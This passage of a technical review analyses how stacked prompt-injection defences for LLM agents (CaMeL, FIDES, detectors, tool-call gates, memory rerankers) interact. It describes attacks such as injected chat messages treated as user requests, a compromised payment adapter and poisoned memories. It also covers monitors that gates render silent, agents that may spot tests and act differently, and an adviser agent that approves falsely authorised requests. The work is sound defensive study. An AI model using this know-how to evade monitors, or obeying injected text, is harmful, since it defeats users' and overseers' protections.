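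In Agent Framework, FIDES runs as software before and after each tool call and leaves the ordinary agent loop in place. How well other controls fit depends mainly on whether the framework hides untrusted results from the main model. By default, it replaces every such result with a variable name, so detectors and spotlighting would have to move, much as they do under CaMeL. If the developer turns hiding off, the main model reads the raw text, the older controls can stay where they are, and FIDES relies on its policy checks. These placements follow from the design, but Microsoft reports no tests of them.

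FIDES normally blocks a call that breaks a policy, but it can be set to ask the user for approval instead. The user's decision then replaces the deterministic guarantee for that call. These requests may well be frequent, because one untrusted item makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it from the context. Frequent requests could make users careless.

Developers also need to check how the framework treats tools they forget to label. The announcement describes their output as trusted, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted. If FIDES trusted the output of an unlabelled email tool, an injection could reach the planner and then pass a policy that requires trusted data. A detector would be a useful second layer because it doesn't depend on the label.

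The documentation also describes a dry run, in which FIDES tracks labels and records what it would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. An operator could use a dry run with hiding switched off to estimate how many false alarms FIDES would add to an existing agent.

### Tests of the whole stack

Google and Microsoft both argue that several layers protect users better than one, but neither company's description of its layers gives an attack success rate for the complete stack. Parker doesn't give the rate but writes that Google tracks it in automated tests. Google also describes testing all the Gemini agent's layers together before launch, with attacks planted in documents, emails and web pages, but gives no results. Microsoft describes a public contest in which more than 800 people produced over 370,000 attack prompts, but doesn't report how many succeeded.

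Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team builds realistic tests. The agent visits what appear to be ordinary web addresses, but a proxy sends each request to a synthetic copy of the site. This makes the agent less likely to detect the test and change its behaviour. The team can plant attacks in visible text, images or labels meant for screen readers.

SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity, a security company, demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers and browser extensions in August 2026. Chrome with Gemini resisted the attacks best, but Zenity still made it delete a user's cloud servers. Google patched all the flaws that Zenity reported. The demonstrations show that an attack could get through Chrome's combined defences, but not how often attacks succeed or how much each layer helps. To measure one layer's contribution, Google would have to repeat the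 same attacks with that layer switched off, as Costa and colleagues did with FIDES's policy checks.

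## How stacked controls silence, break or misinform one another

Google and Microsoft don't publish separate results for each layer of defence, so the evidence on how controls affect one another comes from smaller studies. Most tested ordinary agents, and some tested systems that have little in common with an email assistant, so their relevance to CaMeL is mostly inferred.

### How misses and false alarms add up

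Suppose a detector misses 20% of attacks and a tool-call gate misses 10%. An attack succeeds only if it gets past both:

P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(gate misses, given that the detector missed)

Suppose a detector misses 20% of attacks, a gate misses 10%, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the gate misses 10% of the attacks that get past the detector, and 2% of all attacks succeed. If the detector misses every attack that the gate misses, the gate's miss rate on those attacks rises to 50%, and 10% of all attacks succeed. If the two never miss the same attack, no attacks succeed.

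Narrowing that range requires testing the second control on the attacks that got past the first. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a check on the model's response stopped about 60% of the attacks that had beaten a content filter and a set of guardrails. The check's relevant miss rate in that combination is therefore about 40%, regardless of how many easier attacks it misses.

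The effects of controls on different channels don't multiply in this way, because each control faces attacks that don't reach the others. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* combines signed messages between agents, a sanitiser for tool results, limits on each agent's privileges and an anomaly detector. Together they cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2% across 14 attack routes. Most of that gain comes from covering more routes, so the result depends on how the test divides its attacks among them.

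Stacking weak controls can make leaks less severe without stopping them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model to obey still leaked, but its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences alone. Sandwiching leaked 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds of attack and 3.8% over 277, so the short test made it look much better than the long one did.

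False alarms accumulate too. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless tool results and stops the run each time, a task that reads ten results has a 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40% chance of stopping, provided the alarms are independent. A second detector with the same rate would raise that to 64%. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites a loss of similar size from AgentDojo, where adding a detector to GPT-4o lowered utility from 69.0% to 41.5% with no attacks.

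Under CaMeL, the risk of a false alarm depends on where the operator puts the detector. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts, running it inside the interpreter, where it scans both the meeting notes and Bob's document, would create a nearly 10% chance of wrongly stopping the task. The chance would be 5% if the detector ran just before the quarantined model, where it scans only the notes, provided it gives the same result each time it reads them.

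### A screen and a gate on a live agent

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested one of the most common pairs of controls, a screen on incoming text and a gate on tool calls. They ran an assistant called OpenClaw on a real server and connected it to the web, local files, test email and chat accounts, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Their 169 attacks had five goals, including sending cryptocurrency to the attacker and forwarding a summary of the user's inbox.

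The screen compares incoming text with fixed patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and passes its findings to the gate. The gate then allows each proposed call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review, based on the tool, the arguments, the screen's findings and whether the session has already handled untrusted content.

With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 27.2% of attacks (46 of 169) succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. In a further run of 123 harmless tasks, the gate sent eight of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one. Those nine calls were 1% of the total, but each task made about seven calls, so the defence may have interrupted up to 7% of tasks.

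Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules for the sensitive resources in this test, including the wallet, and they caution that the zero isn't a claim of general protection. They also count an attack as stopped when the gate sends it to a person, which assumes that the person will refuse. Because the figure covers both layers together, it doesn't show whether the screen stopped anything that the gate would have missed. The two layers' errors may also be linked, since when the screen fails to flag an attack, the gate has less evidence on which to block it.

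If the screen and the gate were placed around CaMeL, they would sit at separate points, so the operator would have to build a connection to send the screen's findings to the gate. Without that connection, any rule that depends on those findings would either fail or never apply.

In the undefended runs, all 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded on all five models tested. The team traced this to OpenClaw's runtime, which marked tool results separately but gave messages from any group member the same role as messages from the user. If an operator connected CaMeL to that runtime, an attacker's chat message could reach the privileged model as the user's request, and CaMeL would plan from it even while working as designed.

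### A wrapper that cut off its neighbour

Engineers often combine controls by wrapping one piece of software around another. Bhowmik did this with four defences for an agent's long-term memory, where an attacker can plant text that resurfaces in later sessions. Three check each turn of a conversation before the agent stores anything: a list of eight text patterns, a check on who wrote the turn, and a language model that looks for anomalies. The fourth, a reranker, uses a language model to judge each memory the agent retrieves and drop any that seem untrustworthy.

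Each defence could run by itself, but when Bhowmik wrapped them around one another, the reranker could no longer reach the memory store and every question failed. Bhowmik fixed the fault before the reported runs, and notes that the crash at least made it visible. If the reranker had returned an empty list instead, the agent would have continued to answer without its memories, and a security test might have recorded perfect protection against poisoned memories.

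A similar fault could easily occur around CaMeL. Its programs require structured results, such as a list of emails with separate fields for sender and body, and its policies depend on the labels attached to those values. A detector written for an ordinary agent may return one block of text. CaMeL's program would then fail when it tried to read the sender field, or an adapter might rebuild the fields with the wrong labels. Wrong labels are more dangerous because the task could still finish.

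With the fault fixed, Bhowmik measured how often the defences interfered with five long conversations that contained no attacks. The anomaly detector blocked 0.4% of turns, and the reranker dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged. Because the reranker judged ten memories for each question, independent errors at that rate would have affected about 20% of questions. The actual figure was 14.9%, so some of the dropped memories evidently clustered in the same questions. In a blind check of 50 dropped memories, only two had content that justified dropping them.

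The defences did not detectably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, alone or together, though the test could have missed a loss of a few points. The anomaly detector increased token use by 1.5% and the reranker by 3.0%, and the full stack increased it by the sum of the two, 4.5%.

The check on who wrote each turn never fired because the test conversations didn't record where a turn came from, and the check treated a missing record as "user". This did no harm in a test without attacks. In a live system, the same default would let planted text through whenever another component failed to record its source.

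### The same guardrails around different models

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same stack of guardrails can have different effects on different models. The study simulated the control room of a nuclear power plant, with five language-model agents as operators. An attacker, posing for example as a manager, sent messages over up to ten turns and succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determined from the plant's state.

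The team switched ten guardrails on or off together. These included a check on message signatures, a requirement for two people to approve serious actions and a rule that operators must cite a procedure. A separate setting added a safety adviser agent. The table shows attack success without and with the guardrails. Each figure covers 72 sessions, minus a few lost to simulator errors.

| Starting condition | GPT-5.4-mini | Change in points | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Change in points |
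| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation, adviser on | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Normal operation, adviser off | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Accident, adviser on | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0.0 |
| Accident, adviser off | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |

The paper's discussion places the 11.1-point fall in the accident runs without the adviser, but its detailed results, followed here, place it in the runs with the adviser. Without the adviser, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini became slightly more successful. The guardrails' effect therefore varied within one model as well as between the two models.

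The 16.7-point fall, from 13 successful attacks without the guardrails to one with them, is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.8-point rise, from 24 successful attacks to 31, is much weaker evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The team also used one random seed and generated the attacks separately for each model. The results support the claim that the guardrails helped one model more than the other, but they don't establish that the guardrails harmed Claude Haiku 4.5.

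Lee and colleagues suggest that many guardrails work only when an operator writes a recognisable request for an action, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote loose prose. This explanation would apply less to CaMeL's tool calls, because the interpreter always produces a call with a name and arguments. It could still apply to a detector or a reply check, which has to read whatever prose a model writes.

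The adviser poses a different risk because, unlike a check that can only refuse, a second agent can make a bad request more credible by approving it. With all ten guardrails on during normal operation, adding the adviser reduced attacks on GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but increased them on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. In each case, the same model ran the adviser and the operators. According to the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from people falsely claiming authority that the GPT adviser rejected.

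Using different models may make their errors less alike. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 identical attack sessions against four models, each of which failed in 8.7% to 12.1% of them. At least one model failed in 50 sessions, and all four failed in none. The paper describes these failures as nearly disjoint, but independent failures would give almost the same result, with at least one model failing in about 55 sessions and all four failing in practically none.

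By the paper's estimate, a panel in which any model could veto an action would have stopped all 50. That is an upper limit, because it ignores attacks designed to fool the whole panel. The panel would also block an action whenever any member raised a false alarm.

### When a gate leaves the detector nothing to find

A detector may be silent because an earlier control has made an alert impossible, though an operator might take the silence as a sign that the detector works or that nobody is attacking. *TRADEGAUNTLET* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulated stock market, where gates can reject an order before it reaches the market and detectors look for misconduct in the orders that get through.

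Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to act as a market maker, which means offering both to buy and to sell. Without a gate, it sometimes traded with itself by accident, and the detector raised an alert in 10 of 30 sessions. With a gate, the detector raised no alerts in 30 sessions. But the gate rejects every order that would trade with another order from the same account, so this detector would have raised no alerts whether or not it was working.

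The same problem arises with numerical limits. Let *d* be the amount that other traders typically offer at the best prices. The gate limits an account's waiting orders on one side of the market to *m* × *d*, and the detector triggers only if they reach *k* × *d*. If *m* < *k*, no sequence of orders that passes the gate can trigger the detector. In the experiment, *m* was 2 and *k* was 3, so if *d* is 20 lots, the gate allows up to 40 lots and the detector triggers only at 60 or more.

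A scripted trader placed six orders of ten lots each, traded on the opposite side and cancelled the rest. Without the limit on total orders, the detector raised an alert in all 40 sessions. With the limit, it raised no alerts, and the trader went from an average gain to an average loss. The limit was therefore useful, but the detector's accuracy can't be judged from the absence of alerts.

It also did not mean that manipulation had stopped. Nandi and colleagues used an automated search to find patterns of orders that moved the price without triggering an alert. With price behaviour fitted to Microsoft shares, the best pattern found earned 5.03 units per session from the price movement without a gate, and 2.84 with the gate's limit set at twice the typical depth. A better search might find higher earnings in either case.

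Adding detectors didn't always help either. One detector, trained on examples, caught all 2,400 test sessions that used the patterns from the search. Adding two more detectors couldn't improve on that, but it raised false alarms on a large, honest market maker from 15 to 23 in 100 sessions. The trained detector had learned from patterns of the same general kind, so it may miss some patterns of other kinds.

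CaMeL could silence a detector in the same way. Suppose an operator adds CaMeL but keeps a monitor that raises an alert whenever the agent calls a tool unrelated to the user's task. CaMeL's fixed plan should prevent nearly all such calls, so the monitor would rarely raise an alert even if attackers were still planting instructions in every email. The operator couldn't tell from the lack of alerts how many attacks the agent met or whether any of them changed a value.

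The monitor may still be worth keeping, since it could catch a badly written plan or a fault in the interpreter. But to find out whether it works, someone has to test it on calls that bypass CaMeL. To count attacks, the operator also needs a record of what the agent read and which calls CaMeL refused.

### Facts that disappear between controls

A control can also fail because an earlier component removed a fact it needed. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls this *security-context discontinuity*. Boundary laundering between CaMeL agents is one example.

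The main example is a payment. A gateway approves a transfer of 5,000 from account 17 to `alias:merchant:9`, based on a verified invoice. The alias is a short name for the merchant's bank account. Another program, called an adapter, must replace the alias with the actual account before the payment can go through.

An attacker who controls the adapter can make it insert the attacker's account. The adapter's signature on the result is still valid, because it proves only who produced the payment instruction, not that the account is right. A list of allowed tools accepts the call, because it is still a payment. If the system also issues a one-time permit for the exact payment, but does so after the adapter has run, the permit authorises payment to the attacker. No check compares the final account with the alias that the gateway approved.

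Zheng and Yang propose that each component should have a contract, *C<sub>i</sub>* = (*A<sub>i</sub>*, *G<sub>i</sub>*, *P<sub>i</sub>*, *M<sub>i</sub>*). For the adapter, its four parts could be:

- ***A*, assumptions:** the gateway has authorised this payment.
- ***G*, guarantees:** the output names an actual bank account.
- ***P*, preserved fields:** the amount and the paying account stay the same.
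- ***M*, permitted transformations:** the destination may change only from an alias to the account it stands for.

To check the last part, the system needs evidence from outside the adapter. A trusted directory signs a statement, *w*, that pairs the alias with the merchant's account. A separate verifier then tests whether

*M*<sub>alias</sub>(*v*<sub>in</sub>, *v*<sub>out</sub>, *w*) = true,

where *v*<sub>in</sub> is the destination before the adapter ran and *v*<sub>out</sub> is the destination afterwards. Both must match the directory's statement, which must also be current and belong to this task. The attacker's account doesn't match, so the verifier rejects the payment. If the directory itself is wrong, the verifier will accept the wrong account.

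The paper also proves that a later control can't always make up for a missing fact. Suppose a decision *D* depends on a field *f*, but an earlier component removes *f* from the full record *E* and passes on only the reduced version *q*(*E*). Then there are two records, *E* and *E*′, for which *q*(*E*) = *q*(*E*′) but *D*(*E*) ≠ *D*(*E*′). The later control receives the same input in both cases, so it must either refuse both or risk accepting the wrong one. A Progent-style gate beneath CaMeL faces this problem when it receives Bob's address without the label that records where the address came from.

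### What the CONTINUITY test measured

Zheng and Yang built a prototype and tested it against 32 kinds of fault, such as a dropped source label, a changed destination or a permit used twice. They made 20 variations of each fault in each of four settings (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), for a total of 2,560 attacks.

The full system allowed no harmful action, completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. The best incomplete system, which combined a policy gateway with a permit for the exact final action, allowed harm in 65.6% of attacks because it didn't check what happened between the gateway and the permit. A gateway alone allowed harm in 96.9% of attacks, and a list of allowed tools stopped none.

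These percentages are weak evidence of how often real systems fail. Zheng and Yang are the founders of a security company, and they chose the faults, designed the defence and built the incomplete systems for comparison. The test used no language model. The 65.6% is 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting, so a different list of faults would have produced a different figure. The test, which Zheng and Yang describe as a conformance test, shows that the prototype enforces the rules they wrote for it.

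Removing only the record of where each field came from reopened 24 of the 128 combinations. Removing only the check that an agent's authority never increases reopened none, because other checks rejected the same attacks. That check could still matter if one of the others failed, but an operator who measured each layer only by removing it from a working stack would see no benefit from it.

Zheng and Yang suggest that CaMeL could supply the source records that their system carries to the final check. For Bob's document, CaMeL's interpreter would record that his address came from the meeting notes. Their system could then require a signed confirmation from the company directory that the address belongs to Bob. An email to Bob's real address could go out without the system asking for approval, but an attacker's address would have no such confirmation, so the system would stop the email or ask.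 Nobody has reported a test of this arrangement.

The new layer would still inherit errors from both sides. If CaMeL's interpreter wrongly labelled an address as trusted, the layer would keep that label. It would also have to cover every way the agent can act, and guardscope's tests of background processes and direct connections show that a control can easily miss some.

### What theory says about combining secure parts

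*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) claims that separate defences "rarely compose". The few available measurements can't show how rarely they do, but computer scientists have known since the 1980s that combining secure parts doesn't guarantee a secure whole.

*Noninterference* roughly means that secret inputs don't affect what an outside observer can see. In a classic 1988 result, McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a form of this property but lose it when connected. Later researchers looked for stricter properties that survive connection, and for the conditions under which they do.

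A simple example, not McCullough's own, shows how this can happen. One component holds a secret bit *s*, receives a random bit *r* from a second component, and publishes *s* ⊕ *r*, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. An observer who doesn't know *r* learns nothing about *s*. The second component holds no secret, so publishing *r* seems harmless. But once the two are connected, the observer can combine the published bits to recover *s*. The first component is secure only if *r* stays private, which the second doesn't guarantee.

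CONTINUITY's contracts are meant to expose this kind of mismatch. CaMeL's control-flow integrity depends on a similar assumption, that only trusted text reaches the privileged model. A detector could break that assumption by quoting a flagged email in its error messages.

*Capability-Gated Language Models: Security Composes, Utility Does Not* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studies how to switch off particular abilities, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, inside one model for particular users. Combining two restrictions means applying both to the same model. The paper doesn't test agents, tools or prompt injection, so its results are no evidence that CaMeL and a detector will work together, even though its subtitle sounds more hopeful.

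Even in that setting, the security proof assumes that further restrictions never make a suppressed ability easier to bring out. Vanagas and colleagues found that combining restrictions usually deepened suppression, but individual cases violated this assumption.

The argument about utility does have a parallel in agents. Two restrictions that cause no errors on their own can make every answer wrong when combined. A model answers a question correctly if its preference for the right answer stays above zero. Suppose that preference is 1.0 and each restriction lowers it by 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves it at 0.4, so the answer is still right, but both together lower it to −0.2, and the answer is wrong.

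Tool-call gates can do the same. Suppose the agent can send Bob his document either as an attachment or as a link. One gate blocks attachments and another blocks links to internal files. The agent can still finish the task with either gate alone, so testing each separately would show no loss of utility, but it can't finish with both in place.

Security is easier to preserve here, because a call has to pass both gates. If one gate guarantees that the agent never sends attachments, adding a second control that can only refuse calls won't change that. The guarantee could fail if the second control can approve a call that the first gate refused, or send an attachment by a route that the first gate doesn't cover.
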